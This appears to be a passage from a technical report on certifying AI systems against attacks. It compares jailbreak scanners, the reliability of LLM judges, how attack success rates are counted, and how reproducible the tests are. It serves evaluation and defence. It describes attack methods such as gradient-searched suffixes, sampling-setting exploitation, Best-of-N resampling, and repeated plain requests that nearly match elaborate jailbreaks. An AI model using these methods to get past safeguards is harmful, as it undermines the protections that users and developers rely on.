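### Four scanners in 2024

Brokman and colleagues ran the scanners on four target models in the second half of 2024, using about 5,000 prompts. They also labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand to check the judges. The table gives the ASR for jailbreak prompts in per cent, with what they call the margin of error in brackets.

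| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73 (17.2) | 39 (10.7) | 59 (16.3) | 55 (16.8) |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9 (13.3) | 45 (10.7) | 47 (12.1) | 48.6 (14.3) |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.7 (11.1) | 10 (12.6) | 17.8 (7.2) | 7.8 (3.1) |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8 (0.01) | 7 (0.03) | 30 (15.8) | 9 (8.9) |

If a certificate allowed an ASR of at most 20%, GPT-4o would pass with Giskard or PyRIT and fail with garak or CyberSecEval. The models' ranking also depends on the scanner. Command R has the highest ASR under three of the scanners and the second lowest under PyRIT. Judge errors explain at most part of these differences, because each scanner used its own prompts.

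The margin of error in this paper reflects how often a scanner's judge disagreed with the hand labels, not sampling error. The paper gives no formula for it and reports only that the largest margin, 26%, corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. This margin is for Command R's responses to garak's "context and continuation" prompts, which test for biased or offensive text. The reported ASR was 23%, which is less than the margin of error.

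Some of the smallest margins are hard to believe. The researchers labelled 120 responses for PyRIT's single-prompt attacks, so one mistake would be 0.8%, and a margin of 0.01% can't be a simple share of mistakes. The table may mix fractions with percentages. The hand labels also leave out ambiguous responses, which probably makes the judges look more accurate than they are. For garak's gradient-based attacks, the labels came from tests with known malware signatures, which are much easier to recognise.

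Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak's attacks are the best of the four scanners' because they succeed most often. The attack success rate alone doesn't support this conclusion, since garak's judges counted those successes and had the highest margin of error. The evidence is stronger for their finding that the judges in all four scanners made serious mistakes, which nobody had measured across scanners before.

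The study's figures come from old software, including garak 0.9.0.14 and PyRIT 0.2.2, a development version. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used garak 0.13.0, and garak has since reached 0.17.0 and PyRIT 1.1.0. By late 2025, garak had 33 categories of probe, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) counts Promptfoo, which the 2024 comparison didn't test, among the most widely adopted tools, alongside garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. A certifier shouldn't quote the 37% as the error rate of any current scanner, but it is a good reason to measure that rate.

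### What newer judge studies found

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared two kinds of judge on the same 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses (its recall), and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general language models told to act as judges had similar or better precision, between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

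Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes a judge counts for each one that people found. The classifier counted about 17% too many, and the most lenient language model counted less than a tenth of the true number. A developer who could choose between these judges could change the reported ASR more than tenfold without changing the target's answers. Gao also found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer often reversed the language models' verdicts, which matters if a target's usual style includes such framing.

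*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results, based on 6,642 human labels. It tests four judges designed for safety on the outputs of four target models under several attacks, and concludes that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

This conclusion is narrower than the title suggests because of how the researchers chose the responses. They ran another judge, StrongREJECT, over all the outputs and asked people to label only the ones it flagged. They then balanced the sample so that half the responses were harmful. StrongREJECT would score 50% on that sample, because it had flagged everything in it. Any judge whose verdicts tend to match StrongREJECT's will also score close to 50%, even if it correctly classifies the obvious refusals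 that make up most of a normal test.

The same labels are good evidence about false alarms. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful, or about 22%. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its statement that responses became rarer as their harmfulness rose supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT scored as successes in this collection were harmless.

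Adding more judges may not help. On some types of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. The paper also offers a reduced benchmark of 41 types of request that judges score more reliably, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. This is useful for comparing attacks in research, but a certifier can't drop a type of harm from the test just because judges score it poorly.

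### Correcting the rate for judge errors

A certifier that knows how often a judge errs can correct the ASR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 1978 formula for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless responses it leaves unflagged.

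If the true rate is θ, the observed rate p consists of correctly flagged harmful responses and wrongly flagged harmless ones:

$$p = \mathrm{Se}\cdot\theta + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose a scanner reports an ASR of 30%, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or about 38%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 385 are harmful. The judge flags 269 of them and 31 of the 615 harmless ones, for a total of 300. If the certificate allows at most 35%, the system passes on the raw figure but fails after the correction.

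The corrected rate is less precise than it looks, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a hand-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With 1,000 judged responses and a hand-labelled sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the interval runs from about 30% to 47%. With 500 hand-labelled responses of each kind, it still runs from 33% to 44%. Both intervals include the 35% limit, so neither establishes whether the system meets it.

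In this example, the certifier would do better without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from the test itself, the certifier would know the true rate to within about seven percentage points either way. The corrected judge, with the same number of labels, would give a margin of about eight points. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on a benchmark of chatbot preferences, although a judge model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A scanner's judge is worth calibrating when it is very accurate, or when the certifier will use it on many more tests than people could label.

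When harmful answers are rare, a judge's false positives can make a safe system fail. If the judge's specificity is 0.95, a system that never gives a harmful answer still has an expected measured ASR of 5%, so it would fail a 2% limit however many prompts the certifier used. People can solve this with little effort by reading every flagged response, since there are few at such rates. They would still need to sample the unflagged responses to estimate how many harmful ones the judge had missed.

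Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend the simpler correction of multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. In the example, 269 of the 300 flagged responses are harmful, so precision is about 90% and the correction lowers the ASR from 30% to 27%. This removes the false alarms but ignores the 115 harmful responses that the judge missed, which matter more than false alarms when the claim is that a system is safe.

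Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. If only 5% of responses were harmful, the same judge would flag 35 harmful responses and about 48 harmless ones in every 1,000 responses, and its precision would drop to 42%. The formula with sensitivity and specificity would still work. Lee and colleagues show that it requires the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless responses to be the same in the labelled sample and the test, but the proportion of harmful responses can differ.

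### When error rates don't transfer

That condition often fails when the certifier measures the judge on one model and uses it on another. Models differ in how they refuse, how long their answers are and how many warnings they add, and any of these may affect the judge's scores.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems, A and B, that both produce harmful responses exactly half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each system, but it puts the rate of harmful responses at 46% for A and 60% for B. These figures arise if the judge flags 76% of A's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% of B's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones.

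Using a calibration from A to correct B's rate makes this worse. Suppose the certifier measures the judge on A, finds a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84, and uses them to correct B's observed rate of 60%. The corrected rate is 0.44/0.60, or 73%, which is further from the true rate of 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that evaluators must justify using one calibration for several models. It recommends reporting the sensitivity, the specificity and their sum minus one, known as J, for each model. A large difference in J between two models is a warning that they can't share a calibration. A small difference doesn't show that they can, because models with the same J can still differ in sensitivity and specificity. J is 0.60 for both A and B in the example, so the certifier has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

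Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence of this problem with real models. In one jailbreak study, judges often mistook one Claude version's way of answering safely for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. Which model looked safer in that study also depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave jailbreak success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

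Attacks can change a judge's error rates too. An attack that appends nonsense characters may make the target ramble, and some judges label rambling as compliance. A certifier comparing two attacks on the same model therefore needs labels for the responses to each attack.

Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set a minimum accuracy for a scanner's judge on each set of vulnerabilities. A scanner whose judge falls below the minimum would not qualify for that set, even if the scanner contains suitable attacks. Assessing the tool separately for each type of vulnerability is right, because a lookup in a package index and a test for offensive text have little in common. But accuracy should not be the only measure, since at 80% accuracy, equally vulnerable systems could score 46% and 60%. It would be better to set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, both measured on responses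 from the system under test.

### Whether two rates measure the same thing

A perfect judge would still not make every pair of ASRs comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of some underlying probability and ask what that probability is. They define it with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- success criteria, which state exactly which responses count as undesirable;
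- a goal distribution, which describes the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent;
- conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, and the method of attack.

Two ASRs then support a claim that one system is safer than another if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial would lack it if the trial compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, means the ASRs measure those probabilities accurately, which depends on the judge and the prompts.

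Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, had an ASR of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings the model uses to choose its words, had an ASR of 89%, and its developers concluded that it was the more effective attack.

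For GCG, however, they had generated one response to each request after 500 search steps. For Generation Exploitation, they had generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If each response to a request has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the different strings produced during its search.

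They repeated the experiment with 49 responses from each setting to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts. The share of single responses judged harmful stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one such response out of 49 rose steeply with temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random.

For example, suppose that at a low temperature, two requests out of ten always get a harmful answer and the other eight never do. The ASR is then 20% whether each request gets one attempt or 49. Now suppose that at a high temperature, each of the ten gets a harmful answer 20% of the time. One attempt per request still gives an ASR of 20% on average, but with 49 attempts, almost every request gets a harmful answer at least once. In the real experiment, the higher temperature likewise raised the chance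 of success for many requests from almost zero to a small one.

They also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating a plain request. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 plain requests 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged harmful. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 jailbreak methods and reported an ASR of 88% for the best and below 60% for many of the others. The two experiments used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Certifiers can use repeated plain requests as a baseline, because a tool that can't beat them adds little to the test.

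Those 160 requests also had a validity problem. The study had presented them as violations of AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. In the political category, the study reported an ASR above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that answering would clearly have violated the policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, so a model could count as broken just for answering "yes".

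Comparing categories of harm has a similar weakness. A scanner may report 40% for hate speech and 10% for malware, but nobody has calibrated the two sets of prompts to be equally hard, so the difference may come from whoever wrote them. The comparison would mean more if both sets were random samples of what real users ask.

### One attempt or fifty

Suppose each attempt at a request has an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

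$$1-(1-0.05)^K$$

which is about 92% for 50 attempts. One laboratory could honestly report an ASR of 5% and another 92% for the same system. The one-shot rate estimates how often an attempt works, and the best-of-50 rate estimates how often a persistent attacker gets what they want.

The table adds a second system that never gives a harmful answer but whose judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. These mistakes are also assumed to be independent.

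| Attempts per request | 5% chance of harm, perfect judge | No harm, judge with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

A judge that seems accurate on single responses can therefore make a test with many attempts unreliable. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack, which resamples answers to slightly altered prompts, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks before the results were corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. For a certificate, a person should also read these responses until they find one that is harmful.

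Two systems with the same average one-shot rate can have very different best-of-50 rates. If every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the best-of-50 rate is 92%, but if 5% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, it is 5%. Real systems tend to lie in between, as the prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 in the previous section showed. The certifier therefore needs the results of repeated attempts at each request. Garak saves these in its log, though its summary page doesn't show individual failures.

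Users of a scanner can choose how many attempts it makes per prompt. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which compared reasoning models with other language models, ran 35 garak probes with three responses per prompt. Drawing ten instead would not change the expected share of harmful responses. But if one harmful response were enough to mark a prompt as failed, it would greatly increase the expected share of failed prompts, as the 14% and 40% in the table show.

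Papers have used "Top-1" for both the attack success rate of the best single jailbreak template and the share of requests that at least one template breaks. If a scanner tries three templates on ten requests, and each template breaks three requests that the others don't, the first figure is 30% and the second is 90%. A developer who picks the best template after seeing the results will also overstate how well it works on new requests, so the certifier should choose the template on one set of requests and measure it on another.

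### Before comparing systems or setting a pass mark

A pass mark such as "ASR below 5%" means nothing until the certifier has fixed the quantity it refers to. It should settle the following before anyone runs the scanner:

- **The success criteria.** These need written rules with examples of borderline cases. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted harmful instructions even if they wouldn't work, because the target had tried to comply. A certifier concerned with real damage might exclude them.
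- **The requests.** A person should confirm that complying with each one would break the criteria. The certifier should also say what population the requests represent, since a rate measured on a convenient list applies only to that list.
- **The attacker and the configuration.** This includes the system prompt, the temperature, any filters around the model, the templates and the number of attempts per request.
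- **The way of counting.** The report should say whether the ASR is a share of responses or of requests, and whether one success among several attempts is enough.
- **The judge.** The certifier should fix its version and instructions, then measure its sensitivity and specificity on hand-labelled responses from each system and each type of attack.

A fair comparison of two systems requires the same success criteria and the same way of counting, but not always identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a product used in English and French, where a sound test for toxic speech has to use different prompts in each language. An identical test can also be unfair, for example if one developer has trained its model on the published prompts.

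Even then, the rate covers only the attacks in the scanner. An adaptive attacker may succeed much more often, and hosted models can change after the test.

Using a scanner to find examples is easier to justify. A single harmful response that a person has confirmed proves that the system can produce one, whatever the judge's error rate or the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. It is also closer to what the tools' developers intended. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak for exploration and discovery, and argue that security testing should put these ahead of benchmarking. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers say that PyRIT moved them from fully manual probing to testing by people with automated support.

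When a certifier is looking for examples of a behaviour, a judge with low sensitivity does more harm than one with many false alarms, because it misses examples that the scanner has already found. False alarms give people more harmless responses to read, but they can't produce a false finding if people read every flagged response. The certifier should therefore set the judge to flag too much and have people read what it flags. A confirmed example can justify refusing a certificate if the requirements forbid that behaviour outright. If they allow it at some low rate, the certifier still has to measure the rate.

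## Repeating a test after the software has changed

A certifier may have to repeat a test months later because the developer disputes the result, the product has changed or the certificate needs renewing. By then the toolkit and the libraries it depends on will probably have changed. It helps to check separately whether the same team can rerun the test, whether another team can rerun it with the same files, and whether an independent implementation leads to the same conclusion.

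If a laboratory reruns a test with nothing changed and robust accuracy moves from 48% to 41%, it can't compare either figure with a pass mark until it knows how much the results normally vary. Having a second laboratory rerun the test from the same files shows whether the first recorded everything that matters, but it doesn't check the code, because both laboratories run the same bugs. Rerunning DEEPSEC, for example, would have reproduced its weak attacks. An independent implementation, written from the description of the attack, can expose such a bug. Its score needn't match the original exactly, but it should lead to the same verdict.

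A published test can be hard to reproduce even with its original code and settings. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack study this way, the study's 16-bit number format made the model unstable on their machines, so they switched to another format. Even then, settings that should have given identical answers occasionally gave different ones.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automatically rebuilt published attacks and matched the success rates in the original papers under representative settings. This shows that the papers described the attacks well enough to rebuild them, but not that the original judges scored the responses correctly. In *ASCII Attack* (2026), Gu, Dong and colleagues found that the direction of their main result held in a second, independently generated set of responses, but their five judges disagreed about the size of the effect, which a pass mark depends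 on.

### Random choices and rounding

PGD usually starts from a random point, and a scanner's target model usually picks its words at random. A seed is a number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show what results other seeds would have given. A developer could also try twenty seeds and report only the most favorable result. The certifier should therefore choose several seeds before the test and report all the results.

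Even with a fixed seed, two runs can differ because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together.

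Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how this changes a language model's answer. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most probable next word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead and the rest of the answer diverged.

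One study tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a small set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With the 32-bit format FP32, it was zero. On a larger set of maths problems, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points, even in BF16. The study used maths and coding tests, not attacks. Rounding errors have less room to build up in a short refusal than in a long chain of reasoning, so attack results may vary less, unless the target or the judge is a reasoning model.

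In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batch size affects refusals. On three small models, changing the batch size changed 0.51% of the safety labels. Most of these changes were scoring errors. A manual review of 63 candidates found 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed. The labels changed again for 22 of them with the standard version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and for none with a setting that makes vLLM's calculations independent of batch size.

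At a rate of 0.16%, changing the batch size would alter one or two answers in 1,000. That matters only if the score is close to the pass mark or a single harmful answer is enough to refuse the certificate. But the rate varies by model, and it reached 2.39% for one of the 15 models in a larger comparison. Kadadekar recommends testing the exact combination of software and settings that the product will use. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' advice to use FP32 when the temperature is 0, because a product that runs in BF16 is a slightly different system from the same model running in FP32. A certifier could use FP32 to check that its tool gives repeatable results, and use the product's own format to decide whether the product passes.

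### How much attack results vary between runs

The measured variation ranges from negligible to large. *GenoArmory* (2025), which attacks models of DNA sequences, reports differences of at most 2% across three seeds. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) repeated several attacks on language models that answer from retrieved documents. The standard deviation of the attack success rate averaged between 2.1 and 2.4 points for three of the attacks, and 4.2 points for one that searches by changing words at random.

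*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) found more variation when another language model played the attacker. Over three identical runs, the standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The model with the largest standard deviation had a mean ASR of 53.3%, which is consistent with runs of 40%, 60% and 60%. With a limit of 50%, it would have passed one such run and failed the other two. The published figures suggest that each condition contained only six or ten tasks, so a single changed outcome would move the ASR by 10 points or more. Testing more tasks is part of the remedy.

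An overall rate can also stay almost the same while individual results change. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models under 20 combinations of seed and temperature, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. At temperature 0, where only rounding and the judge should vary, between 5% and 12% still did. If 60 of 1,000 requests change from refusal to compliance and 55 change the other way, the ASR rises by only half a percentage point, although 115 results have changed. Laboratories that compare results should therefore do so request by request.

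The judge adds its own randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked a judge about each response ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". The attack success rate (ASR) was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict, but it didn't drop when the judge's temperature was 0. One attack's ten-verdict ASR was 86% at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. The ten-verdict rule itself accounts for much of these drops, because a judge that flags a response 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

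Monteuuis and colleagues recommend this strict rule because it screens out lucky successes. It suits research on which attacks work reliably, but it would make a certificate too lenient, since an attacker needs only one harmful answer. The certifier would do better to set the judge's temperature to 0 and have people read the borderline responses. Monteuuis and colleagues also consider the attack's seed unimportant for ranking attacks, although changing it moved most of the rates by up to 20 points on sets as small as ten prompts. A pass mark depends on the rate itself, which they advise averaging over at least three seeds.

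Three runs may not be enough. If the standard deviation between runs is 7 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 4 points, and the average of nine runs about 2.3. But when the number of attempts is fixed, *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) points out, every repetition leaves room for one fewer distinct attack. With 3,000 attempts, a certifier can try 3,000 attacks once or 300 attacks ten times. One compromise is to try many attacks once, then repeat a random sample of them to measure the variation.

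### Changes behind the same name

Updating the toolkit can cause a more systematic change in results than chance does. If a test script calls PGD without setting the number of steps, the toolkit uses its default. If a later version lowers that default from 100 steps to 10, the same script will run a weaker attack without raising an error. The certifier can prevent this by writing out every setting, including those that match the current default.

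Updates to the underlying libraries can have the same effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the things that alter numerical results even with fixed seeds. It adds that software can make a language model's output identical from run to run, but that this has drawbacks. Preprocessing can also change, because two versions of an image library may resize the same photograph slightly differently. For language models, even the white space around a prompt can matter. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) includes a case study of how white-space tokens affect an attack on Llama 2.

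A hosted model can change without any update on the certifier's side. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a set of attack strings that had worked on 44% to 50% of requests to GPT-3.5, depending on where the requests came from. After the strings were published, their success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. The measurements date from 2024, but providers can still patch models this way. A laboratory that ran the test after such a patch would get a much lower rate than one that ran it before, and both results would be correct for the version tested.

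Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a hosted model repeatable either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted Claude models ten times each. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Many of the differences may have been harmless rewording, but a borderline refusal could change too.

Hosted judges have the same problem. In the earlier example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 reported an ASR of 30% when the true rate was about 38%. If the provider improved the judge's sensitivity to 0.90, it would report about 38% on the same responses, and a system with a limit of 35% would go from pass to fail without having changed. A certifier can detect such a change by running the judge on the same few hundred hand-labelled responses before each test.

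Service failures can be mistaken for failed attacks. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each as attackers against one deliberately vulnerable system. Claude Sonnet 4 fully succeeded in 61 runs, but an overloaded service cut 39 of its runs short. If none of those 39 succeeded before the interruption, every uninterrupted run was a success. Reporting only the 61% success rate would have made the target look safer than it was, so the log has to record service errors separately from failed attacks.

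### How long toolkits stay in development

A certifier also needs to know whether anyone will still be fixing bugs in the toolkit next year. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, studied the development history of 28 public tools. They started with 11 from an earlier comparison, then searched GitHub using 43 terms. Of the 334 further candidates, they kept 17 that were reusable, documented, openly licensed and meant for testing robustness.

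A tool counted as active if its main branch had received at least one commit (a recorded change to the code) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The five active tools were ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, including Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and AutoAttack. The owner of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived it.

The paper estimates how long tools last using a survival method from medical statistics that can include projects that are still active. The median time from first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. The estimated chance of still being active was 92.44% after one year and 30.42% after five, though 27 projects are too few to support that much precision. The paper also gives a second set of figures, with a median of 2.89 years, 85.7% after one year and 25.5% after five. The medians differ by almost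 exactly 180 days, so the lower figures may count a project as inactive from its last commit and the higher ones from 180 days later. On either set of figures, a toolkit chosen when it is new is likely to become inactive within about four years.

Evasion attacks, which feed misleading inputs to a finished model, made up 89.1% of the tools' attack support. The tools offered little support for data poisoning, hidden backdoors or model theft. Only three of the 28 tools were for large language models, and these didn't include garak or PyRIT, so the survival figures may not apply to those leading scanners. The search also favoured popular projects written in Python.

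Much of the recorded maintenance concerned compatibility. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' bug reports and proposed changes for certain keywords, and found 320 that mentioned an API, the set of commands through which other programs use the tool. Half of the closed records had been open for less than five days, but the average was 54 days because a few stayed open much longer. The median for backward compatibility, which keeps old scripts working with new versions, was about 33 days, based on only 15 records. These times don't measure how much work each record took, but they still give a certifier good reason to expect that an update will sometimes break its test script.

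Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool can still be usable. Researchers still treated AutoAttack, a fixed suite, as the standard test in 2026. A finished tool may need few changes until a framework update breaks it. A new commit can fix a bug or add one, so commits don't measure correctness. ART is active, but its closed bug reports and requests took an average of 173 days to resolve, and anyone who installs its latest release, from July 2025, won't get the commits made since then. Activity is a reasonable guide to whether a reported bug will get a response. The certifier has to run the installed version on cases with a known answer, such as the UG100 dataset, to find out whether it works.

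### Freezing a version or updating it

If a certifier always uses the same version of a toolkit, it can compare this year's score with last year's and treat every applicant alike. But the attacks become outdated, and developers learn to pass the tests. *Jailbreak Foundry* warns that outdated collections miss newer kinds of attack and so hide weaknesses. A frozen toolkit also keeps its bugs, and it may not run on new hardware or with a model that needs a newer framework.

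Updating the toolkit fixes this but makes a changed score hard to interpret. Suppose an image classifier passed last year with a robust accuracy of 58%, against a pass mark of 55%. This year's version scores 50% with the current toolkit and fails. The developer says that the product is as good as before and the test has become harder.

If the certifier kept last year's model and toolkit, it can find out whether a change in the result came from the model, the toolkit or both. It runs both versions of the toolkit on both versions of the model, using the same images and the same ε. The table shows three possible outcomes, with robust accuracy in per cent.

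| Explanation | Old model, frozen toolkit | Old model, current toolkit | New model, frozen toolkit | New model, current toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack became stronger | 58 | 51 | 57 | 50 |
| The model became weaker | 58 | 57 | 51 | 50 |
| The new model has a weakness that only the new attack finds | 58 | 57 | 57 | 50 |

If the attack became stronger, the product should still fail, although the developer is right that it has barely changed. The old model would also fail against the new attack, so the certifier has to reconsider last year's certificate too. If the model became weaker, the developer has to find out which change weakened it. If only the combination of new model and new toolkit scores badly, the new model may contain something that hinders the old attack, such as a filter that removes gradients.

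Before drawing any of these conclusions, the certifier should check that the frozen toolkit still gives 58% on the old model. If it now gives 54%, something outside the frozen files has changed. A container, which packages a program with its libraries, preserves most of the software but not the GPU or its driver.

The certifier's verdict should count an image as broken if either version breaks it, which is how AutoAttack combines its four attacks. If the frozen version breaks images that the current one misses, the update may have made the toolkit worse in some respect. The certifier can look for the cause by testing the commit halfway between the two versions, then halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. Searching even ART's entire history of about 13,000 commits would take at most 14 tests, if a single commit caused the change and the test is repeatable.

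With language models, the certifier should first have the same judge score the old and new responses, so that a change in the judge isn't mistaken for a change in the model. It also has to repeat the runs, because a difference of a few points may be due to chance. Once a provider has replaced a hosted model, nobody can run the old version again, so the certifier can rescore its saved responses but can't try new attacks on it.

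A workable policy is to freeze the toolkit during each round of certification and update it between rounds, so that all applicants in a round face the same test. A bug that hides successful attacks, like the discarded successes described earlier, is a good reason to update sooner and retest the systems that narrowly passed.

### What to record

Repeating a test depends on what the first laboratory saved. *SoK* (2025) describes a framework that logs the prompts, responses, judge decisions, settings, query counts and timestamps of every attack test. For models run locally, these records allow an exact replay if the hardware and software stay the same. For hosted models, the paper treats each result as a measurement tied to a date.

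The record below would work for both classifiers and language models. A hash is a short value that is computed from a file and, in practice, changes whenever the file does.

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Toolkit | Repository address, release number, exact commit and any local changes |
| Dependencies | Every library with its version, a copy of the container, the driver, and the type and number of GPUs |
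| Model | Hash of the model file, number format, preprocessing and system prompt; for a hosted model, the provider, exact model name and dates |
| Data | The inputs themselves, in order, with their correct labels and a hash |
| Seeds | One for each source of randomness, chosen before the test |
| Settings | Every setting of the attack and the model, including defaults and batch size |
| Query budget | The limit for each input, and the number of queries the attack actually used |
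| Judge | Version or hash, instructions, temperature, and results on the hand-labelled responses |
| Raw outputs | Every adversarial input, response, score and verdict, with errors and interrupted runs marked |

The raw outputs are the most valuable item if the software later stops working, because anyone who can run the model can still check a saved adversarial image. The laboratory has to save the image exactly as the model received it, because JPEG compression or rounding to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file can undo a small adversarial change.

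Some of this could go into an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) explains that an AIBOM extends the software bill of materials, a structured list of a program's components, to models and datasets. Programs can read an AIBOM, whereas a model card mainly describes a model's behaviour and intended use for human readers.

Proposed AI bills of materials already have fields for parts of the test record. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes software dependencies, test datasets, evaluation metrics and testing parameters. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds hashes of the model, the container and the outputs to CycloneDX, an existing format for bills of materials. The hash of the outputs can show that nobody has altered them since the test, but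 a certifier needs the outputs themselves to check a disputed claim that an attack succeeded.

Owotogbe and colleagues argue that an AIBOM should record a robustness tool's name, commit or release, supported framework versions, evaluation settings and maintenance status, along with the date and rule used to determine that status. A year later, a reader can still check an entry such as "ART, at least one commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026", whereas "ART, active" would mean little.

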